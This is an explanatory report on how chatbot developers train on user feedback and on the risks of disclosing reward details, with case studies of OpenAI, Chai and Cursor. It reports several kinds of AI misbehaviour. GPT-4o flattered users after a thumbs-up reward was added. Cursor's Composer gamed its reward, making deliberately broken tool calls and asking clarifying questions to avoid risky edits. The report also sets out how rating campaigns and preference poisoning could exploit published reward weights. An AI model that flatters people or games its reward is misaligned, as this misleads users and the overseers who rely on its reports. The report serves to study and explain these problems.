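# The risks of disclosing how user feedback enters chatbot training

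## How user feedback enters training, and what there is to disclose

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on how people react to the answers. Services such as ChatGPT put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and a click on either can become part of the data used to train a later version of the model. Companies rarely publish how much influence these ratings have. Users have reason to want this information because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so a chatbot trained heavily on ratings may learn to flatter. Companies may withhold it because disclosure could help rivals copy their methods, organised groups coordinate ratings to steer the model, or attackers slip false ratings into the training data.

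How serious each of these dangers is depends on the path a rating takes from the button to the model.

### From a reaction to a score

Training starts with pretraining, during which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This makes the model fluent, but not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training then teaches it to act as one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its post-training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and several reward signals score each answer. A reward signal is any score that makes similar answers more or less likely in future. In the simplest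 arrangement, the developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. An update to the model's internal numbers then makes answers with high totals more likely and answers with low totals less likely, and the process repeats with the next prompt.

The developer chooses what the signals measure. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The signals and their weights make up the reward composition, which OpenAI says shapes "the behavior we get at the end of training".

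"Reinforcement learning from human feedback" often refers to feedback from paid raters, who compare answers under the developer's instructions. A user-feedback signal is a reward signal that the developer computes from the reactions of ordinary users. The two are easy to confuse because companies combine the sources. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains in a footnote that the company compared GPT-4 with its predecessor by having hired labellers judge answers to 5,214 prompts that users had submitted. A company that says it uses "human feedback" has therefore not yet told its users whether it trains on their own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

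Users' reactions can enter training by three routes, the best known of which is through a reward model. The developer collects preference data, meaning records of which answers people rated higher or lower, and trains a second model to predict how people would rate an answer. The developer needs this model because reinforcement learning produces vast numbers of new answers that no user has seen. The model's predicted rating for each new answer serves as one of the reward signals. A rating on one answer therefore changes the predicted scores of similar answers, including answers to prompts for which nobody rated any answers, and this matters a good deal for anyone worried about manipulation.

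A developer can also leave out the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the rated answers, making the answers people liked more probable and the others less so. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used technique, does this with pairs of answers. This method has no separate score for ratings and no weight in the ordinary sense. Users' influence depends on how many rated examples go into the training mix and how hard the developer trains on them, so a company using this method would have to disclose different numbers.

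The last option is to keep ratings out of training and use them only in tests before launch. In its tests, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their usage patterns. These ratings don't change the model, but they can help decide which candidate is released. If a company keeps picking the best-liked candidate, its models will drift in the same direction as if it had trained them on likes, only more coarsely. OpenAI has combined both routes, using thumbs data as a reward signal and in tests before launch, but it hasn't specified whether it trained on the thumbs data directly or through a reward model.

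### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of a business plan that will lose money. The model writes two answers, a candid one that points out the losses and a flattering one that praises the idea. Two reward signals score each answer from 0 to 1 (the scores here are invented). The primary signal, which measures correctness and helpfulness, is 0.8 for the candid answer and 0.6 for the flattering one. The other signal, a reward model's prediction of a thumbs-up, is 0.4 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one.

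Let the primary signal count in full and let the feedback signal have weight *w*. The totals are then:

- candid answer: 0.8 + 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9*w*

The flattering answer starts 0.2 behind and gains 0.5*w* from its better ratings, so it wins once *w* exceeds 0.4.

| Feedback weight | Candid total | Flattering total | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | the candid answer |
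| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | neither |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | the flattering answer |

Real training works with many answers at a time and shifts probabilities in small steps, so one prompt does not turn a model into a flatterer. Over many prompts of this kind, though, the direction of these steps matters, and it reverses between 0.2 and 0.5.

The threshold also depends on how the developer defines the weighted sum. If the weights for feedback and the primary signal must add up to 1, the same scores put the threshold at 2/7, or about 0.29. Readers told that "user feedback has a weight of 0.35" would therefore also need the other weights and the scales to tell which answer scores higher.

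Publishing the weight, *w*, would let someone planning a coordinated rating campaign, in which many accounts rate in concert to change what a system learns, work out whether it could succeed. If the answer they want to win trails by 0.2 on the primary score, its predicted rating has to lead by more than 0.2 divided by *w*. At a weight of 0.2, the lead would have to be more than 1, which the scale does not allow. At a weight of 0.5, any lead above 0.4 is enough.

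A low weight is less reassuring than it looks. The primary signal may hardly distinguish two answers on matters of taste or political opinion. If one answer trails by only 0.05 on that signal, a rating gap above 0.25 is enough to put it ahead at a weight of 0.2. However, a campaigner who knows only the weight still doesn't know the answers' primary scores, how many ratings it takes to move a predicted score by 0.4, or which accounts' ratings get past the abuse filters (the rules or models that discard or discount suspicious ratings before training).

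### Five levels of disclosure

"Disclosing how feedback is used" can therefore refer to five levels of disclosure, which are worth separating because a user, a rival and an attacker each learn something different from them.

| What the company publishes | What a user learns | What a rival learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it uses feedback at all | A press on a button may affect later models, so an opt-out has a point | Little that it could not have guessed | Ratings are a way in |
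| The list of signals | Whether popularity is among the things the company rewards | Which signals may be worth building | Which behaviour to fake: thumbs, say, or long conversations |
| The weights | How far being liked can make up for being wrong | The outcome of tuning experiments that it would otherwise have to run | How large a rating gap a campaign has to produce |
| The abuse filters | Whether the company guards against campaigns, and whether an unusual but honest rater gets ignored | Methods of defence | How to make false ratings look genuine |
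| The data | What people really rewarded, at a possible cost to the privacy of those who wrote the prompts | Raw material for its own reward model | Which topics have few ratings and would be cheap to tip |

Users have the most interest in the weights, because only the weights determine whether the candid or the flattering answer wins. A rival would probably gain more from the data, because weights transfer poorly between companies. A value of 0.5 that suits one company's reward model may be quite wrong for another's, which has learned from different people and distributes its scores differently. OpenAI writes that it is "always experimenting with new signals" and that each has its quirks, so a finished set of weights would still spare a rival some of those experiments.

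Knowing how the filters work would help an attacker most. An attacker who can get past them can find out the rest by trial, but knowing that a gap of 0.4 is enough is useless to someone whose ratings are all discarded. The data would help too, because an attacker could use it to train a copy of the reward model and test an attack on that first.

### The objections as developers have put them

The competition objection has the clearest record. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI named reinforcement learning from human feedback as part of the training but withheld further details of the architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Other developers have since taken similar positions. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described information about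 its licensed data, synthetic data, training set size and the purpose of each data-processing step as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The statement appears in the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in 2025 as part of a comparison between companies. Anthropic did not apply it to user feedback, so extending the argument to reward weights is an inference, though a natural one.

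The legal form of the argument is a trade-secret claim. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. xAI makes this claim in its challenge to California's training-data law.

The other two objections are about manipulation. On these, the GPT-4 report says only "safety implications", which the passage doesn't explain, so the argument has to be inferred from how feedback enters training. A coordinated rating campaign needs many accounts and some idea of whether ratings can change the outcome, and published weights would provide the second. Preference-data poisoning means inserting false or malicious ratings or comparisons so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, for instance by recommending a certain product whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. A poisoner may need far fewer entries than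 a campaign does, but they have to get through the filters, so the fourth and fifth levels matter more here than the weights. The two threats overlap, since a campaign with fake accounts is also a crude form of poisoning.

Both manipulation objections assume that describing a defence weakens it. Whether it does depends on how detailed the description is. In a related area, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked developers how they keep outsiders from stealing their models. Eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at the level they asked for reduces security little, if at all. They asked what kind of measures companies used, not what the settings were. A company could describe its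 abuse filters in the same way, confirming that it looks for groups of accounts whose ratings follow the same pattern without giving the threshold at which it discards them.

### What developers publish now

The same index is the broadest measure of what foundation model developers make public. Foundation models are large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition supplied their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the public information themselves. Every company could contest its scores before publication.

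The average was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall from 2024 partly reflects changes to the test. Wan and colleagues added 55 indicators, made several others stricter, and left only nine unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Four of the 100 indicators are closely related to user feedback. One covers the main sources of usage data that go into training, another how users learn of this, and a third the learning objective of each training stage. The fourth, "feedback mechanisms", covers whether the developer discloses a way to submit feedback and a summary of the main categories it receives, but not how the feedback affects the model. None of the indicators requires a list of reward signals or their weights. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces the sample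 answer that would earn the point for learning objectives. The answer's only sentence on reinforcement learning from human feedback says that this stage aligns the model's outputs with human preference judgments. A company could score 100 without telling its users whether training favors candid or flattering answers.

The makers of popular chatbots do poorly even by this undemanding standard. For its o3 model, OpenAI got no points for sources of usage data, notice to users, training stages or learning objectives. Anthropic got the point for notice because it tells users how to opt out, but it missed the point for sources. It had mentioned data from Claude users who opted in, but Stanford CRFM could not tell which products that covered. About half of the 13 companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions.

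IBM scored 95 points overall and earned every point for disclosing the resources and methods behind its model. Wan and colleagues conclude from such differences between companies that silence is largely a company's choice, since nothing in the market prevents near-complete openness. This weakens the competition objection, though perhaps only slightly for user ratings. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses, whose buyers ask for such documentation. Companies with a mass-market chatbot have far more user ratings to learn from, so they have more to lose by describing how they use them.

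More recent documents disclose a little more about user data but do not describe rewards. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), last updated on July 30, 2026, follows a form prescribed by European law. It confirms that OpenAI may train on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. It does not mention ratings, reward signals or weights, and OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional field for other information about data processing. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Opus 5 is vaguer about where user data comes from. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, notes that Anthropic's document does not list the services from which the company collects user data.

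These summaries reach the first of the five levels. Elsewhere, the two companies have partly reached the second. OpenAI has named the broad qualities it takes into account, and Anthropic has written that it trained Claude 4 with techniques "including human feedback", a set of written principles, and the training of selected character traits. The word "including" means Anthropic's list may be incomplete, and neither company's account gives the weight of each item.

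### Three compromises

Companies have options between silence and full publication. Partial disclosure means publishing some elements of the reward composition, such as the list of signals, and withholding others, such as the weights or the abuse filters. Delayed disclosure means publishing the details after the company has replaced the model or the signal, or after a set time. Auditor-only disclosure means showing the details only to a regulator or an independent examiner bound by confidentiality.

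OpenAI was considering something like the last of these as early as the GPT-4 report. Directly after explaining why it was withholding technical details, it said it planned "to make further technical details available to additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI named no third party, set no date, and kept the final decision on what to publish.

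## OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI published part of a reward composition after an update to ChatGPT, which had several hundred million users, went wrong. The company named a suspect reward signal a week after it finished releasing the model trained on it, but left out the numbers. The episode is therefore a fair test of delayed, partial disclosure, although OpenAI had not planned it as one.

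### From rollout to explanation

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to ChatGPT's models, OpenAI wrote that the new version was better at technical problems and at choosing what to remember, and that the company had made "subtle changes to the way it responds". OpenAI did not mention ratings in the entry.

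Users complained almost immediately that the model flattered them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

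OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. In it, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on "short-term feedback" and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It mentioned that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, but only as general background. A fuller statement, which also describes the post-training procedure, followed on May 2.

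### The mechanism OpenAI gave

The update included fresher data, changes to the memory feature and "an additional reward signal based on user feedback", which OpenAI computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs signal probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

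As in the invented example of the business plan, adding a second signal that opposed the primary one was enough to make the model sycophantic, even if the primary signal still distinguished good answers from bad ones as well as before.

OpenAI's wording is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. The company called its finding an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It did not report training the same update again without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away, which would be the most telling experiment. Its staff also publicly offered other explanations. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of the team responsible for the model's behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user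 feedback. Both remarks appear in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which four former technology officials from US regulators and the Justice Department wrote about the episode.

A bigger gap in the explanation is that the version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was reportedly sycophantic too. This finding comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reconstructed the events for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. The company went back to the March version anyway, because reverting further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

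If the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was new in April, it can't explain flattery in March. OpenAI may have already used ratings in some other form, as its first statement suggests, or something else in the training may also have rewarded agreement. OpenAI didn't publish enough for outsiders to tell which.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tests a candidate model in several ways before launch. The GPT-4o update did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already included an instruction to avoid it. Anthropic had already built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

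The A/B test, OpenAI's usual trial of a new model on a small number of users, also went well. But the user reactions OpenAI counted included thumbs ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A model trained to please raters will naturally do well when raters judge it, so the test was not an independent check on the reward. A larger test group would not have fixed this.

OpenAI has expert testers talk to each candidate model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted well to it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

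Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI says that nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who said that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could just about be true if the discussion never made it into a formal test report. Still, a reader of OpenAI's statement would probably conclude that staff had only a vague sense that something was wrong, when some had already identified the problem as sycophancy.

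Four employees also told the reporters that users of the winning candidate were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI mentioned only "usage patterns" in its statement, without indicating how much this counted. The company chose what to include in its account, and the rest came from employees, some of them anonymous, about seven months later.

### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

Measured against the five levels of disclosure, OpenAI's two statements reached the second level in part and touched the third.

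| Level | What OpenAI published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Use of feedback | It trains on thumbs ratings from ChatGPT | When it started |
| List of signals | One new signal from thumbs ratings, alongside a "primary reward signal" | What exactly the primary signal measures, and the full list of other signals |
| Weights | The direction of the change: the primary signal lost influence | Any figure, before or after |
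| Abuse filters | Nothing | Whether it screens ratings at all |
| Data | The source of the ratings | How many it used, what share of the total this was, and who gave them |

OpenAI published all this after it had withdrawn the update, as a policy of delayed disclosure would require. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". But it didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction, or whether it would keep using thumbs ratings as a reward in the meantime. Anyone hoping to manipulate the model through ratings had therefore learned of a method that might still work.

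### What outsiders did with the account

The second statement was much better received than the first. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer whose blog on language models is widely read, had called the first "relatively thin". He compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. He was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers.

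Former staff could also ask better questions. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, followed up on the company's admission that it had no launch tests for sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), posted six days after the second statement, he asked what such tests would have shown and whether the repair had worked. An outsider can investigate both questions by testing the model, without knowing the reward weights.

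Answering other questions requires OpenAI's cooperation. In July 2025 Georgetown Law listed several: which metrics decide a release, how the April update scored on them, who approved it, and what OpenAI changed afterwards. The former officials pointed out that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. In November Georgetown Law (2025) turned some of these complaints into recommendations, including published approval procedures for new releases and independent audits.

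The July brief also shows a drawback of publishing the direction of a change without a number. It stated as fact that OpenAI had "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", but OpenAI had written only that it added a signal and that the changes together weakened the primary one. Nobody outside the company could have checked the brief's claim in July. It was a good guess, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that OpenAI's own teams blamed too heavy a weighting of exchanges that users liked.

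State officials applied OpenAI's description of its update to the whole industry. On December 10, 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand better safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Inside Investigator quotes the letter's definition of a sycophantic output, which includes "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI had used the same words on May 2 to describe the update. The attorneys general asked the companies for commitments by January 16, 2026.

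People suing OpenAI could use the account as evidence of what the company knew and how it made decisions. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose teenage son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn in their *First Amended Complaint*. Adam had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the faulty update, so the May statement is better evidence of the company's testing habits than of the model he was using. Even so, a company's lawyers would rather it not publish an admission that it launched a product despite its testers' doubts. Fear of lawsuits may well be part of why companies don't disclose more, though it is not among the three objections to disclosure.

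### Whether rivals or manipulators profited

There is no public record of a rival gaining from OpenAI's account or of a group using it to plan a coordinated rating campaign. This is only weak evidence that disclosure is safe, because a rival that benefited would have no reason to announce it and competent manipulators would keep quiet. OpenAI has published nothing about suspicious ratings that would let outsiders detect a campaign, and a successful one might look just like a change in ordinary users' tastes.

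The account also gave competitors and manipulators little they could use. Any competitor with a thumbs-up button could have thought of rewarding its model for positive ratings, and the useful lesson was that doing so can backfire. Manipulators learned that ratings had counted in at least one update, but not how large a gap in ratings would change an answer or which ratings would be discarded. Even if this disclosure did no damage, publishing the weights and filters applied to ratings could still be harmful.

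The users who changed OpenAI's plans acted openly. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, many people missed the older model's warmth and protested until the company brought it back. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and users protested again. Fortune (2026) reports that by then 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. A small, determined group had kept an agreeable model available for another six months, and nothing suggests that they needed to know how ratings enter training.

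### The goblin reward

A year later, OpenAI explained another training reward with unintended effects, this time with figures. *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, describes a harmless fault in which OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. It didn't look alarming at the time. The mentions became more common after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and OpenAI looked into them again.

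OpenAI found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for their chatbot. This setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI then compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing either word higher.

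The company had applied this reward only when the Nerdy setting was on, yet the habit spread to answers without it. This happened partly because developers reuse some of a model's answers as training examples. Once the reward had made goblins common in those answers, training on them made the model even more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to limit mentions of the creatures.

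This explanation came more than five months after the first clear sign, compared with one week in the sycophancy case, but it was much more informative. OpenAI identified the signal, measured its bias, described how the effect spread and confirmed that the signal was gone, though it still gave no weights. The lower stakes may have made it easier to be candid, since attorneys general are unlikely to get involved over a model's references to goblins. OpenAI also doesn't describe the Nerdy reward as based on users' ratings, so it had less reason to worry that the details would help a rating campaign.

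The same kind of audit would have answered the main question about the April 2025 update, which is how strongly the thumbs signal favoured flattery. OpenAI could have taken pairs of candid and flattering answers and published how often the signal scored the flattering one higher, while keeping the signal's weight and the abuse filters secret. The figure would have been of little use to a manipulator, because it describes what ordinary raters like and doesn't show how many false ratings would change the outcome.

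OpenAI does not explain every failure in such detail. On June 6, 2025, five weeks after its second statement on sycophancy, it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that it had deployed less than a week before. The version was supposed to improve the length of answers, but the company's monitoring tools had detected "an increase in content flags". OpenAI did not say what kind of content was flagged or which part of the training was responsible.

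### The promise to explain updates

In its May 2025 statement, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had told users too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates proactively and to include their known limitations. It had disclosed little in August 2024, when it introduced a new version of GPT-4o with a joke about "bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it did not yet have a good way to describe how the answers differed.

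The *Model Release Notes* up to August 2026 show that OpenAI kept the promise only in part. In June 2025 it listed limitations for two releases. An upgrade to voice mode could cause odd variations in pitch and, rarely, sounds resembling advertisements or background music, and the o3-pro model could not generate images. But the notes have no entry from when OpenAI deployed the withdrawn o4-mini version, so readers of the notes first learned of it when OpenAI was already withdrawing it.

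Between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI announced six updates to the Instant models, which handle everyday conversation, and described the intended effects, sometimes quite specifically. In March 2026, for example, it told users that GPT-5.3 Instant would end fewer answers with teasers such as "You'll never believe…" None of the six announcements lists known limitations, although the last one warns that a writing and coding feature would no longer be available. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want* covers a further update to GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI again emphasized the benefits, such as better identifying the goal behind a question.

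OpenAI disclosed some changes in the notes only after making them. In an entry of February 4, 2026, it said that more than three weeks earlier, on January 10, it had cut the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spends on a problem at two settings, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It had also cut the time at a third setting by mistake, and was now restoring it. As in April 2025, the company had adjusted a model to suit what users seemed to like.

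When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, it wrote that the update "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. This could mean that employees had read complaints and adjusted the training, or that thumbs ratings had again served as a reward. OpenAI's promise to publish limitations did not cover rewards, so the company could have kept it without telling users how it had used their feedback.

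## Companies that published how they reward user reactions

OpenAI has kept most of its reward composition private, but several other developers have published a good deal about theirs. If such details are valuable to rivals, this openness should have harmed the companies, or at least somebody should have copied them. The two most useful cases are Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with invented characters, and Cursor, which makes a code editor. Both train on what their users do and have direct competitors.

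### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Hiring people to rank replies by how engaging they are is slow and expensive. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) instead took their labels from how people used the Chai app. They tried counting a reply as good if the user kept writing after it, if they did not press the button for a different version, or if they gave it enough stars in a survey that the app attached to 5% of replies.

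A reward model learned to predict these labels from the recent conversation. It had 124 million parameters in most tests, compared with the chatbot's 6 billion. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Chai did not use the scores to retrain the chatbot. Users' reactions can therefore shape a product without changing the chatbot model, and a company that disclosed only its training rewards would leave this out.

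Chai then gave separate groups of new users different reward models and followed them for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

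The label that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. A competitor could not easily have guessed this, and would probably find it more useful than any single weight.

Star ratings, the study's closest equivalent to a thumbs-up button, were a poor training signal. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84.3% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. Training the model to predict three stars or more worked better, lengthening conversations by 9.8%.

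The paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" where a result should be. According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in the main tables is about 51%. The retention results seem more reliable, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

The most important finding for the competition objection is that training the reward model on ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5. Based on the line that Irvine and colleagues fitted to their results, a rival using the same method with 62,000 replies, the smallest dataset Chai tried, would lengthen conversations by about 4%. Chai, with 24 million replies, lengthened them by 50%, although about 14 points of this came from showing the reward model more of each conversation.

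According to the paper, Chai also released the anonymised conversations, the labels and the code, which would put it at the fifth level of disclosure for everything except abuse filters. The release did not give others access to the app's audience, which let Chai test each new version on thousands of people and collect new reactions every day.

The company, which now writes its name CHAI, has since published a timeline of its progress. In May 2023 it began training the chatbot itself to make users less likely to end a session. By June it had trained its reward model on 100 million signals, and in March 2024 it adopted direct preference optimisation, which it credits with a 20% rise in engagement. The timeline gives revenue of $70 million a year in 2026. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company press release from July, gives revenue of over $100 million and a staff of about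 15. It adds that the app was then going through Apple's review process.

These are the company's own figures, and Chai might have grown faster if it had kept its methods secret. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a ruinous loss to imitators. Chai's later disclosures are also much less detailed than the 2023 paper. The company writes only that it worked on "optimization targets and data selection" for an August 2024 upgrade, without naming the targets.

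The pressure on Chai has come from other sources. In March 2023, the month the paper came out, a Belgian widow alleged that her husband had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive chats on the app. In April 2025, two US senators asked Chai to describe its safeguards and explain how it trained its models. In March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator reported that the company had not pointed users to support services after detecting self-harm in their messages. A company facing such inquiries would find it awkward to defend a published reward for continued conversation.

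### Cursor's reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab model suggests code while a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab or rejects it by continuing to type. In 2025 Cursor described how it uses these choices as rewards, without a reward model.

Such a reward also teaches the model when not to make a suggestion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accepted suggestion earns 1 point, a rejected one loses 0.5, and no suggestion scores 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), or 1.5*p* − 0.5. This is positive only when *p* is above one third, so the model should learn to withhold suggestions that are less likely than that to be accepted. Raising the penalty to 1 point moves the threshold to one half. In general, with a reward of *a* and a penalty of *b*, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*).

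A rival that learned the two numbers would therefore know how much interruption Cursor thinks its users will tolerate. It would still need to find out how much its own users tolerate and, more importantly, it would need a model that can estimate *p*, which requires a large number of accepted and rejected suggestions.

*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the developers of RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework, had rebuilt Cursor's method by October 2025. They modified an open-source editor plug-in to report an acceptance when the user pressed Tab, and a rejection if the user did something else or let ten seconds pass. Cursor, by their account, handled over 400 million requests a day, but they didn't have enough real users, so they had another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score the suggestions from 0 to 10 in place of people.

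The small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, passing that of a model from the same family with about 20 times as many parameters. However, the AI judge that supplied the rewards also scored the test. Like OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o, this shows that the model learned to produce responses that its judge rated highly. It remains unknown whether programmers would accept more of its suggestions.

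JetBrains competes directly with Cursor and has users of its own code editors. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) describe how JetBrains uses small separate models to decide when to request a suggestion and whether to show it. They call Cursor's account promising and suggest that a single model trained on live feedback might replace their separate ones. This is the clearest sign that a rival took an interest, but they list the idea under future work, and the paper doesn't indicate that JetBrains had acted on it.

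Their paper also shows how hard user data can be to collect. JetBrains had usage logs from thousands of people, but for privacy reasons it gathered the surrounding code only from internal users, 126 of whom supplied the training set. To get unbiased data for a new model, it also had to switch off the existing ones, which made the product noticeably worse temporarily. Programmers accepted about 31% of the suggestions they saw, so an average suggestion would score slightly below zero under the invented reward above.

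Outsiders sometimes discover what companies in this market keep secret. De Moor and colleagues mention a programmer who took apart the software of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and found the simple statistical model that decided when to make a suggestion. This method works only on parts of a system that run on the user's own computer, so it would not expose the rewards used in training.

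### Training on live use, and what went wrong

Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests it before release. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the trained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

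In the post, Cursor openly describes two ways Composer learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failure. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

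Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users than in simulated tasks, because people who are trying to get work done will complain. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The sycophantic GPT-4o shows that this condition can fail. Programmers also find out fairly soon whether code works, while someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan may be happy with flattery for months.

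The post does not list the signals behind Composer's reward or give their weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) goes further, but stops at a similar point. Cursor writes that it added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished, again without weights. It does publish the formula for a penalty on long answers, where *x* is a weighted total of the text the model produces and the steps it takes:

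C(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

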